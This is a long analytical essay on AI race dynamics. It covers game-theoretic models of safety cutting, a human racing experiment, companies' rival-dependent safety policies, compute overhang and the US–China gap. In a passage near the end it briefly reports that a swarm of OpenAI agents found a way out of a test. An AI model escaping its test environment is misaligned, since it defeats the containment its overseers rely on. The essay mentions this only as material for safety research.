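More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader's margin shrinks. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

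More surprisingly, teams can have a stronger incentive to cut safety when they know how close their rivals are. A team that knows it is almost level with a rival can win by cutting safety slightly, but a team that doesn't know where it stands gains much less from the same cut, because the cut probably won't decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams in 2013 mostly didn't know where they stood, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which methods would work. But companies now compare their models on public benchmarks every few weeks.

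The model leaves out a lot. Each team decides only once, so it can't respond to what its rivals do. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also points out that the model assumes a disaster hurts every team equally.

*To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, replaces the single decision with a repeated one. Developers need a certain number of rounds to achieve supremacy in some field of AI, and in each round they choose safe or unsafe development. Safe development costs more and takes longer. Unsafe development risks a setback, which in the main version of the model affects only the developer who took the risk.

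The outcome depends heavily on how many rounds it takes to reach supremacy. If supremacy is near, the final prize is large compared with what developers earn along the way, and those who ignore safety tend to win. Those earnings matter more when supremacy is distant. Han and colleagues had particular applications of AI in mind and considered popular expectations of AGI unrealistic, but their result suggests that a nearer prize makes unsafe development more tempting.

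### Where a racing company stops slowing down

Neither of these models quantifies how much racing speeds up AI development. Gan (2026) tries to estimate this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* by adding rivals to his model of takeoff, in which safety research gradually lowers the hazard. Each of N companies uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, chooses a constant share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. If nobody causes a catastrophe, every company has a valuable business, and one also wins commercial leadership. Arriving earlier than its rivals improves a company's odds of winning leadership.

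To find where each company stops slowing down, let V be the drop in cumulative hazard if every company delays by one more month.

Under a common rule, all the companies slow down together. Each month of delay costs them r, the monthly discount rate, because they receive their money later, but one of them still wins the same prize. They should therefore keep slowing down as long as V is greater than r.

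A company that delays alone gets a worse bargain. It makes only its own system safer, so cumulative hazard falls by V/N. It still loses r, and it also loses some of its chance of winning. In Gan's model a month's head start multiplies a company's odds against each rival by e^κ. (This e is the mathematical constant, not enmity.) With N equal companies, a month's delay therefore costs a company about κ(N − 1)/N² of its probability of winning. If π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain, that loss comes to κ(N − 1)π/N of the company's expected payoff. Delay is worthwhile only if

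V/N > r + κ(N − 1)π/N

and multiplying by N gives

V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan's baseline has three companies, with r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. Companies under a common rule keep slowing down until another month would reduce cumulative hazard by only 0.0025. A racing company stops slowing down when another month would still reduce it by 0.083, 33 times as much. The table shows how this affects takeoff, along with two intermediate cases.

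| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(Gan doesn't give the 37 months, but it follows from his formula for arrival dates.)

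The common rule in this model sets the speed that maximises the companies' own combined payoff, with no weight on anyone else's life, so it is not the rule a cautious government would choose. All the companies would prefer this slower pace, but none can get it by slowing down alone, so they race to a 75% chance of losing everything.

If one company alone cut its capability research to 0.06%, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule achieves. Stopping alone would therefore help in this model, but by Gan's formulas the company's chance of winning the prize would fall from one third to about 1%.

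### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

Unlike companies under a common rule, racing companies compete for a prize, and each ignores the two thirds of the benefit of a lower hazard that would go to its rivals. Gan's estimate of how much of the extra danger comes from the competition depends on which of these two differences he removes first.

Removing the reward for speed lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 63 of the 69 points between racing and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. If each company first has to account for all the hazard it adds, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the reward for speed then closes the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the reward for speed closes 65% of the gap.

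None of these figures is more correct than the others, because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private gain, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the hazard as it would otherwise have.

Gan's inputs are also scenario values, not measurements. He again took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, then chose the κ that makes companies race at exactly that speed. Without a contest, his companies would slow down until another month saved only 0.0075 of cumulative hazard, so the contest must account for the rest of the 0.083. This assumes that the companies know how dangerous the race is.

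Developers who see the danger may still think it is small enough to justify racing. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest explains 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when he removes it second. If the chance is below about 12%, the companies in his model would race at full speed even without any reward for arriving first. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5–10% for extinction or a similar disaster. Those estimates cover a longer period than takeoff, but someone with roughly that view would behave as the leading companies do even without competing for a prize. So how much of the race comes from competition, and how much from confidence that things will go well, depends on what the people in charge privately believe.

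The results also depend on other guesses. With two companies instead of three, the chance of catastrophe is 53%, and with four it is 81%. If a head start were worth half as much, the chance would be 49%. Nobody has measured how much a month's lead improves an AI company's odds of dominating the market.

The 69-month delay is probably too long even under the model's assumptions. A research share of 0.06% is nearly a complete halt, and the companies accept it because they lose only about 3% a year by waiting. The model leaves out their revenue from customers and their foreign rivals, and real companies also have debts and impatient investors. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule leaves the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

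Gan also finds an unexpected alternative to a common rule, which is for every company to immediately publish everything it learns about capabilities. Nobody could then get ahead, and each company's research would make every system more dangerous, including its own. In the model, the companies then choose to slow down to the common pace. But real companies publish late or not at all, and anything they publish also reaches competitors abroad.

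### When rivals can restrain each other

In Gan's model each company chooses one level of research and sticks to it, but real companies watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full racing. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research and institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than a racing firm's capability. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk doesn't fall as the firm moves further above the threshold. The firms care only about profit.

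Suppose, for example, that racing instead of keeping to the safety threshold adds 40 percentage points a year to a firm's profit growth, and that a rival who races subtracts 20. If both race, each gains 20. The firms compare these gains with the effective hazard, the constant yearly hazard that would harm a racing firm as much as the actual, changing hazard does.

- Below 0.2 a year, the firms race. Slowing down together would cost them more growth than the extra safety is worth to them.
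- Between 0.2 and 0.4, both would be better off pacing, which means deliberately slowing down so that safeguards can keep up. But slowing down isn't worthwhile against a rival that will race whatever happens. The firms can settle into either pattern.
- Above 0.4, it pays to slow down even if the rival never does, so permanent racing can't last.

A hazard of 0.2 a year means an 18% chance of disaster every year, so firms that care only about profit would accept risks that few people would. If capabilities raised profits faster, both cut-offs would be higher. Firms that also cared about the people they might kill would slow down sooner.

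In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a firm wants to race only if it expects its rival to race. A firm that races does so because it lacks assurance that its rival will hold back. When the heads of competing companies all say they would slow down if the others did, they are describing this situation, if they mean it. People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the rival does, but that comparison is wrong in this range. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, also disputes the comparison and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the danger.

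Pacing doesn't work from every starting point. If the leader is already far above the safety threshold, it would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up, and its existing models would stay dangerous while it waited, so it prefers to keep its lead and keep racing. Faster progress on safety and greater patience make pacing easier to sustain.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms learn about a rival's progress only when it releases a model, a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a larger lead before anyone responds. In the middle range, pacing survives only if that delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model can't respond to each other, so they can use it only to tell when a small cut in safety would win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to catch cheats. AI companies make many decisions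 over several years, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. Even so, openness probably helps companies that have already agreed to slow down much more than companies that haven't.

Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so it doesn't show what happens when there are more. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Beyond a critical market size, the firms race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off on average.

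Racing despite the danger can be rational, because a firm that quits removes only its own contribution to the danger. Its rivals can still cause the catastrophe, and the firm has given up its chance of the reward. This model comes closer than the others to describing a developer who sincerely fears AGI and builds it anyway.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation helps under some conditions. But with fewer companies, fewer people would control the most powerful AI, which is one of the routes to catastrophe.

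### An experiment with people

All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the repeated race into an online game to test how people behave. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338.

Participants played in pairs, each representing a company competing with the other's. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum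 of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

These rules reward even a very small lead. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose Safe tie with 59 points each. If only one of them switches to Unsafe for one round, that player takes the whole prize and can expect about 103 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only 27.

Participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time. The data supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Their willingness to gamble, measured separately, didn't predict their choices in the race. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

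The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis after those predictions failed. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a third, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. The effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, where the effect of position didn't depend on the players' last moves, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often instead. One likely reason is that choosing Unsafe is how players get ahead.

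The rival's last move was a much better predictor. When a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless and better evidence that people copy a reckless opponent, though neither result establishes a cause.

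A game like this can test whether ordinary people respond to the incentives in a model, and can show that unsafe choices can spread between strangers who have no ideology or grudge. We can't infer from it what a company's board would do with billions of dollars at stake. In the game, a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, and a disaster that kills people may trouble a player's conscience more than losing £2. Every pair also competed under the same rules, so the experiment can't measure how much competition itself added to the risk-taking. To find out whether falling behind causes risk-taking, researchers could randomly make some players start a few steps back.

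### What belief in near AGI adds

A six-month lead matters little if AGI is thirty years away, because rivals have decades to catch up. If AGI is two years away, the lead may last until AGI is built. It could also grow, if the first company to automate AI research then advances faster than its rivals. In Gan's model, people who believe this would give κ a higher value. Doubling κ raises the share of computing power devoted to capability research from 50% to the maximum of 95%, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%.

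Fear discourages racing, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model a higher hazard makes firms more willing to pace. Expecting AGI soon and expecting it to go well therefore both encourage racing. Someone who expects AGI soon but dreads it has reasons both to hurry and to hold back, and which are stronger depends on how much worse they think it would be if a rival built it first.

Talk of a race affects that last judgement. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage", and that the survival of the free world would be at stake in a race with China. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, that is an enmity close to 1. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, also includes enmity in its model of two competing states. In that model, how far each side will cut corners depends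 on enmity, how much each side knows, and how much performance it must give up for safety.

*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that racing is in nobody's interest. They think international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits people hope to get from winning, with much smaller risks. That would be a strong answer if cooperation were available, but someone who doubts that a rival would keep its word can agree that cooperation would be better and still race.

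Talk of a race can also create one that didn't exist. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president claiming that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was far ahead, but it still built about a thousand intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union built more in response. A company or government that hears its rivals are racing can't safely wait to find out whether they are.

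*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which weakens public debate about the risks, and that the least cautious developer may end up deciding the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to train a leading model today, so the number of developers whose caution matters is much smaller than 72.

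In February 2026, 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% that it was advancing too slowly, according to a philosophy teacher on LessWrong. Once his students understand the argument that superintelligence could kill everyone, they tend to ask why people are still building it. The standard answer is that if these developers stopped, someone else would build it.

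### Founders who wanted to get there first

Several of the leading companies exist because their founders believed that AI would be built anyway and that it mattered who built it first. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They started OpenAI with that aim, and Anthropic's founders later left it to give safety a higher priority. In March 2023 Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, registered his own AI company, xAI, and signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

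Each founder could reasonably think that the world would be safer with a more careful group in the lead. But each new company added a competitor, and in most of the models, more competition makes everyone less careful. In Gan's baseline, going from two companies to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%.

The physicists who built the atomic bomb provide a precedent. Many joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had no serious prospect of building one. Joseph Rotblat resigned, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. By then they also had a nearly finished project, an employer with its own plans, and a problem they wanted to solve.

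AI developers face real rivals, which makes it harder for them to stop. They also have investors. A founder who decides the company should stop may not be able to stop it, because the board, shareholders and staff would all have a say, and many of them would lose a fortune.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' own safety policies are the best evidence that competition affects what they are willing to promise. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed weaker safeguards if another developer crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk.

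In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. The publication Transformer headlined its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new condition closely resembles the formula s = Δ/e, in which the leader takes safety precautions only in proportion to its lead. It may well be an honest account of what one company can do alone. But it permits Anthropic to continue in the case that Armstrong and colleagues found most dangerous, in which two developers are nearly level and know each other's strength.

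OpenAI had already made its safeguards conditional on those of its rivals in April 2025. It revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the rival. In its 2018 charter, by contrast, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

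A promise that depends on rivals isn't necessarily cynical. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model is also conditional. Each firm holds back only as long as the other does, and the threat to resume racing helps deter both from doing so. This works only if the firms are already pacing and each can see what the other is doing. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies let each company judge for itself whether a rival has gone too far. If it judges wrongly, or in its own interest, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest.

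### The race to the top

Anthropic responds to the charge that it feeds the race by saying that it also starts what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a company with one of the best models adopts a safety practice and customers, employees and governments then ask its rivals why they haven't done the same. Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, so people who care about safety should be among those building it. It adds that these people need leading models to study, and that a company with weak models would have much less influence over its competitors.

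The best evidence that other developers imitate Anthropic's safety practices comes from the months after it published its 2023 policy. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. Both tied safeguards to dangerous capabilities, as Anthropic had done. Imitation isn't the only explanation, because the British government had also asked companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

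Critics answer that companies copy one another's speed as well as their safety practices. Anthropic finished its first version of Claude in 2022 and chose not to release it, partly to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, after less than a year of restraint. A year later, Anthropic had become one of the companies setting the pace. Its Claude 3 Opus outscored OpenAI's GPT-4 on many benchmarks, and OpenAI and Google had to respond. Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic, which was founded to be careful, of gambling with people's lives.

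The February 2026 change strengthens the critics' case. Most of the practices that spread after 2023, such as testing models and publishing reports, were compatible with developing at full speed. The promise to pause required a greater sacrifice, and Anthropic, the company that was supposed to lead the race to the top, lowered its own standard when it found that sacrifice too great.

Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much good a careful newcomer would have to do. Suppose a third company joins two that are already racing, and its example persuades all three to raise safety research from 5% of their computing power to 25%. They respond to the lower danger by putting more into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 54%, compared with 53% for two companies and no newcomer. On these invented but consistent numbers, a fivefold industry-wide increase in safety research would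 only roughly offset the effect of the extra competitor.

That comparison assumes that without Anthropic there would be no third company and the other two would have been no worse. Anthropic's defenders can reply that its founders would have gone on strengthening OpenAI, or that some less careful company would have taken its place. If so, there would be about as many competitors with or without Anthropic, and nearly all of the improvement in safety research would count in its favour.

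## Could slowing down make AI more dangerous?

Some people who take the danger seriously still oppose slowing down, partly because it would delay medical and economic benefits and partly because they think it could make AI more dangerous. Computing power could build up and then cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and less careful developers could take the lead. Safety researchers could be left with models too weak to learn much from, and whoever enforced the slowdown could gain too much power.

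### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as computing power, that builds up during a pause in AI development and allows a sudden jump in progress when the pause ends. Suppose governments ban the training of stronger models for two years, but chip factories keep running and the world's AI computing power doubles every six months. By the end of the ban, computing power will have grown 16-fold. Without the ban, developers would first have trained models with two, four and eight times the original computing power, and people could have tested each one. With the ban, the first new model could use 16 times the original computing power without those intermediate steps.

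Gan's calculation of when a pause helps omits this problem because it assumes that a company resumes the path it would otherwise have followed.

In the worst case, a two-year ban would cause no delay beyond the day it ended. If progress came only from computing power, a company could start the same training run that day as it would have without the ban. Researchers would have spent two years working with old models and missed all the ones in between. But progress also comes from better software. If software normally contributes as much as chips do, and doesn't improve during the ban, the ban would leave developers one year behind where they would otherwise have been.

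An overhang helped start the present boom. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI designs. The world's AI computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between the beginning of 2022 and May 2026, doubling roughly every five months, so the six months in the example is realistic for a boom.

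A ban would probably slow the growth of computing power, because it would weaken the reason to buy chips. Companies would still need them to serve customers, but few investors would pay for enormous training clusters that nobody was allowed to use. If computing power doubled once a year instead of every six months, a two-year ban would leave a fourfold overhang instead of a sixteenfold one. The slowdown depends on investors believing that the ban will last. If they expect it to end soon, they will want to have the chips ready.

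Sixteen times the computing power also doesn't make a model 16 times as capable, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. Very large training runs fail in ways that smaller ones don't, so engineers would probably work up to the full size over some months. Testers would get a few intermediate models, but much less time with each.

Governments could limit the jump by lifting the ban gradually. If they let the largest permitted training run double every three months, twice the usual pace, the limit would take another two years to catch up with the available computing power, and researchers could study each model trained in the meantime. Governments could also restrict the production of chips instead of their use, so that no unused stock builds up. Lifting a ban on training gradually would be politically difficult, because companies might by then own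 a fortune in underused chips and would press hard for the limits to end quickly.

### OpenAI's case for an early start

OpenAI once treated overhang as a reason to hurry. In February 2023 Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people there thought the safest combination was a short timeline and a slow takeoff. He expected that if AGI came soon, developers would coordinate more easily and a smaller overhang would make takeoff slower. That would give people time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

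A long timeline with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, because it would add years of preparation. The argument therefore depends on the claim that waiting makes takeoff faster. That claim had a fair case behind it in 2023. Only a handful of companies were near the frontier, nearly all of them Western, and most of their leaders acknowledged the danger. A later takeoff might have involved more developers, less cautious ones, and far more spare chips. Researchers and legislators may also learn more from a month with nearly dangerous models than from a month years earlier, in which case giving up several early months for one late one makes sense.

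A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Lovely objected that the project would enlarge the overhang Altman had warned about. Lovely didn't expect Altman to get the money, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. Daniel (2024) reports in *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* that Altman told his critics they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about failure.

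A large stock of chips can contribute to a fast takeoff even if the chips are in constant use, because a company can switch them from serving customers to training a new model or running huge numbers of AI systems as researchers. That weakens one answer Altman could have given, that busy chips are not an overhang, even though the industry was indeed short of computing power by May 2026.

The short timeline that OpenAI wanted now looks likely, but the slow takeoff is still in doubt. The Decoder reports that the company came to expect AGI through steady improvement rather than a sudden breakthrough, which would fit its original hope. But in September 2026, OpenAI announced that its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, and that agents were doing much of the troubleshooting (Fortune, 2026). People still had to step in during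 more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed, so this was not yet a runaway process. Still, the speed of takeoff now depends on how well AI does research as well as on spare chips, and building AGI sooner does nothing to slow the progress that comes from AI doing research. Coordination was also difficult, and the heads of the leading companies did not back the idea of a slowdown until September 2026.

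### Would a less careful rival take the lead?

If the most careful developer slows down alone, a less careful one may build the first dangerous system, and the world will get much the same AI with fewer safeguards. An American law could hold every American company to the same pace, but it would not bind developers in China.

Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules that govern it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and so "every month counts", according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Amodei wants to slow down, but Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the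 Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tried to work out what Chinese developers would do if American ones slowed down. It started from an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. It then considered how much larger the gap would be if Chinese developers could not follow American work.

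The Institute for Progress, a think tank, found that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capability has risen with computing power in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model, the institute estimated that China makes up about six and a half months of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. ChinaTalk's summary is that Chinese developers are 6–7 months behind and would be 13–14 months behind without American work to follow.

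ChinaTalk calls this approach "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind one another. Besides distillation, it includes buying older training data at a fraction of the original price, using efficiency tricks that American companies have already shown to work, and stealing secrets. A developer that depends on drafting gains less from it as the gap to the leader narrows, and cannot use it to take the lead. So if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would probably gain on them for a while and then slow down too.

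ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI to automate research, would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. This fits the institute's figures, which put the value of a sixteenfold advantage in computing power at 13 months. If every doubling adds the same number of months, each adds a little over three, so American companies that gave up half of their computing power would lose about a quarter of that lead. Alternatively, they could keep building at full speed but test each model for an extra six months before releasing it. Chinese developers would then wait six months longer for new models to copy, and the true gap might not shrink at all. This would allow more time for testing but would not slow the growth of capabilities.

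The estimate has several weak points. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, which leaves out the time American companies keep their best models to themselves. ChinaTalk's author would add two months for this, as a personal guess. Evidence on distillation is scarce. The author thinks six and a half months is too low, but has no measured figure for the other kinds of drafting. Other estimates of the gap differ. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate from Mozilla that put models with freely downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, three to six months behind. The article suggests the gap could grow to nine months.

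An average across many tests also hides the skill that matters most for takeoff. China appears to be closest to the United States in coding by AI agents, which is also where its developers have copied most. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed 16 million suspicious exchanges with Claude, about 13 million of which came from a campaign by the company MiniMax that focused on such coding. AI research is mostly software work, so a Chinese developer could be closer to the United States in the ability to automate research than it is on average.

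Even if the estimate is accurate, it leaves little room for the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If Chinese developers keep their usual pace, the United States can delay by six or seven months before they catch up, whether it stops completely for that long or works at half speed for twice as long. The lead would grow to 13 or 14 months, just over the one-year minimum he wants, only if Chinese developers could copy nothing. A longer delay requires them to slow down too, either by agreement or because they cannot go faster.

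In November 2026 the American government tried to limit China's access to advanced computing power by requiring licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of it to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rentals supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

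There are signs that American pressure is slowing Chinese AI developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its November date for its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This comes from unnamed sources, and Moonshot says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from a new architecture, not from copying.

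Successfully blocking distillation would lengthen the American lead, but it would also remove part of the reason to expect China to slow down automatically if America did. Chinese developers who couldn't copy American models would depend on them less, so an American slowdown would do less to slow their progress.

Chip controls may also weaken over time, because they push Chinese developers towards Chinese hardware. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that 2027 would be critical in showing whether such hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy that puts catching up in chip production first. If that strategy succeeds, a six-month slowdown would put the American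 lead at much less risk than a ten-year one.

Qian doubts that any lead would feel long enough. People in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead before slowing down, but none of them could say how far. They also worried about Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. "Get ahead first" can therefore become a permanent reason not to slow down. This is a fair criticism of how officials use the argument, but it doesn't refute it, because a rival six months behind could still overtake a country that stopped for two years.

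### Racing can defeat its own purpose

Keeping the lead by racing might be more dangerous than losing it. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. A government races because it thinks superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. A rival that agrees has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeds. Racing also leaves less time to make sure anyone can control the superintelligence. And if the government wins, it gains so much power that its own citizens may no longer be able to restrain it.

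Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung develop this case in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They see good reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war. Officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, strikes on data centres might not end a rival's programme, and both sides have nuclear weapons. But they think this could change if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Rival governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each may also misjudge who is ahead.

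Aschenbrenner argued that a lead makes AI safer because the leader can "cash in" part of it by pausing for extra alignment work at the critical moment. Rendall and his co-authors reply that he assumed that China would not attack first, that it would then accept American terms or be defeated with acceptable losses, and that Washington would care enough about safety to use its lead for it. They see little sign that Washington cares that much. A lead makes AI safer only if the leader eventually slows down, and a government that has spent years telling its voters that every month counts will find that hard.

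They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, since neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and controls that surrounded the development of nuclear weapons. The United States has even loosened some of its limits on selling advanced chips to China. These facts are reasonable evidence about both governments' public policies, but a secret programme would be hard to see, and Chinese companies are clearly competing as hard as their chips allow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had also argued in *Against racing to AGI* that spies could quickly erase a winner's advantage. If so, being a few months ahead or behind would matter less than racers think.

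These arguments work best against a government that wants to dominate the world by reaching superintelligence first. They are weaker against one that only wants to avoid falling far behind, because a moderate military advantage can be valuable even when preventing it isn't worth a nuclear war to rivals. They also don't show that a country can safely slow down by itself, since a rival that keeps going can lose control of its AI.

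The leader can reduce that danger by sharing its safety methods. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. The same reasoning applies to alignment research, since nobody wants a rival to lose control of superintelligence. But sharing only works for methods that are easy to adopt, because a rival in a hurry may refuse any that slow it down.

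### Safety research needs capable models

OpenAI also wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and that treating safety and capabilities as separate subjects was a mistake. If that is true, a company that stops improving its models may also stop learning how to make them safe.

Amodei relies on this argument when he dismisses the idea of a 2023 pause but supports slowing down now. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The contrast is plausible. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents found a way out of a test. No swarm could have done that in 2023, so nobody could have studied how agents behave when it happens.

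Amodei's view that the idea of a pause was unpersuasive in 2023 is less secure. A pause then would have given governments more time to set up evaluation institutes and write laws, and researchers more time to learn how language models work inside. None of this work requires a model that can break into another company's systems. Amodei also had a commercial reason to hold his view, because his company was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

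The argument shows only that an early pause achieves little, not that it makes AI more dangerous. The models of 2023 posed hardly any risk of catastrophe, so keeping them in use for another six months would have been safe. An early pause does harm only if the total time available for pausing is limited. If the United States can pause for only six months in total before China catches up, it should pause when researchers would learn the most from the extra time.

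On Gan's measure of safety knowledge, six months of work removes about 6% of the danger ahead if researchers with weak models gain 0.01 a month. At 0.086 a month, the rate in Gan's scenario, it removes about 40%. Both rates are illustrative, but anyone who believes current models are several times more informative than those of 2023 should expect a gap of roughly this kind.

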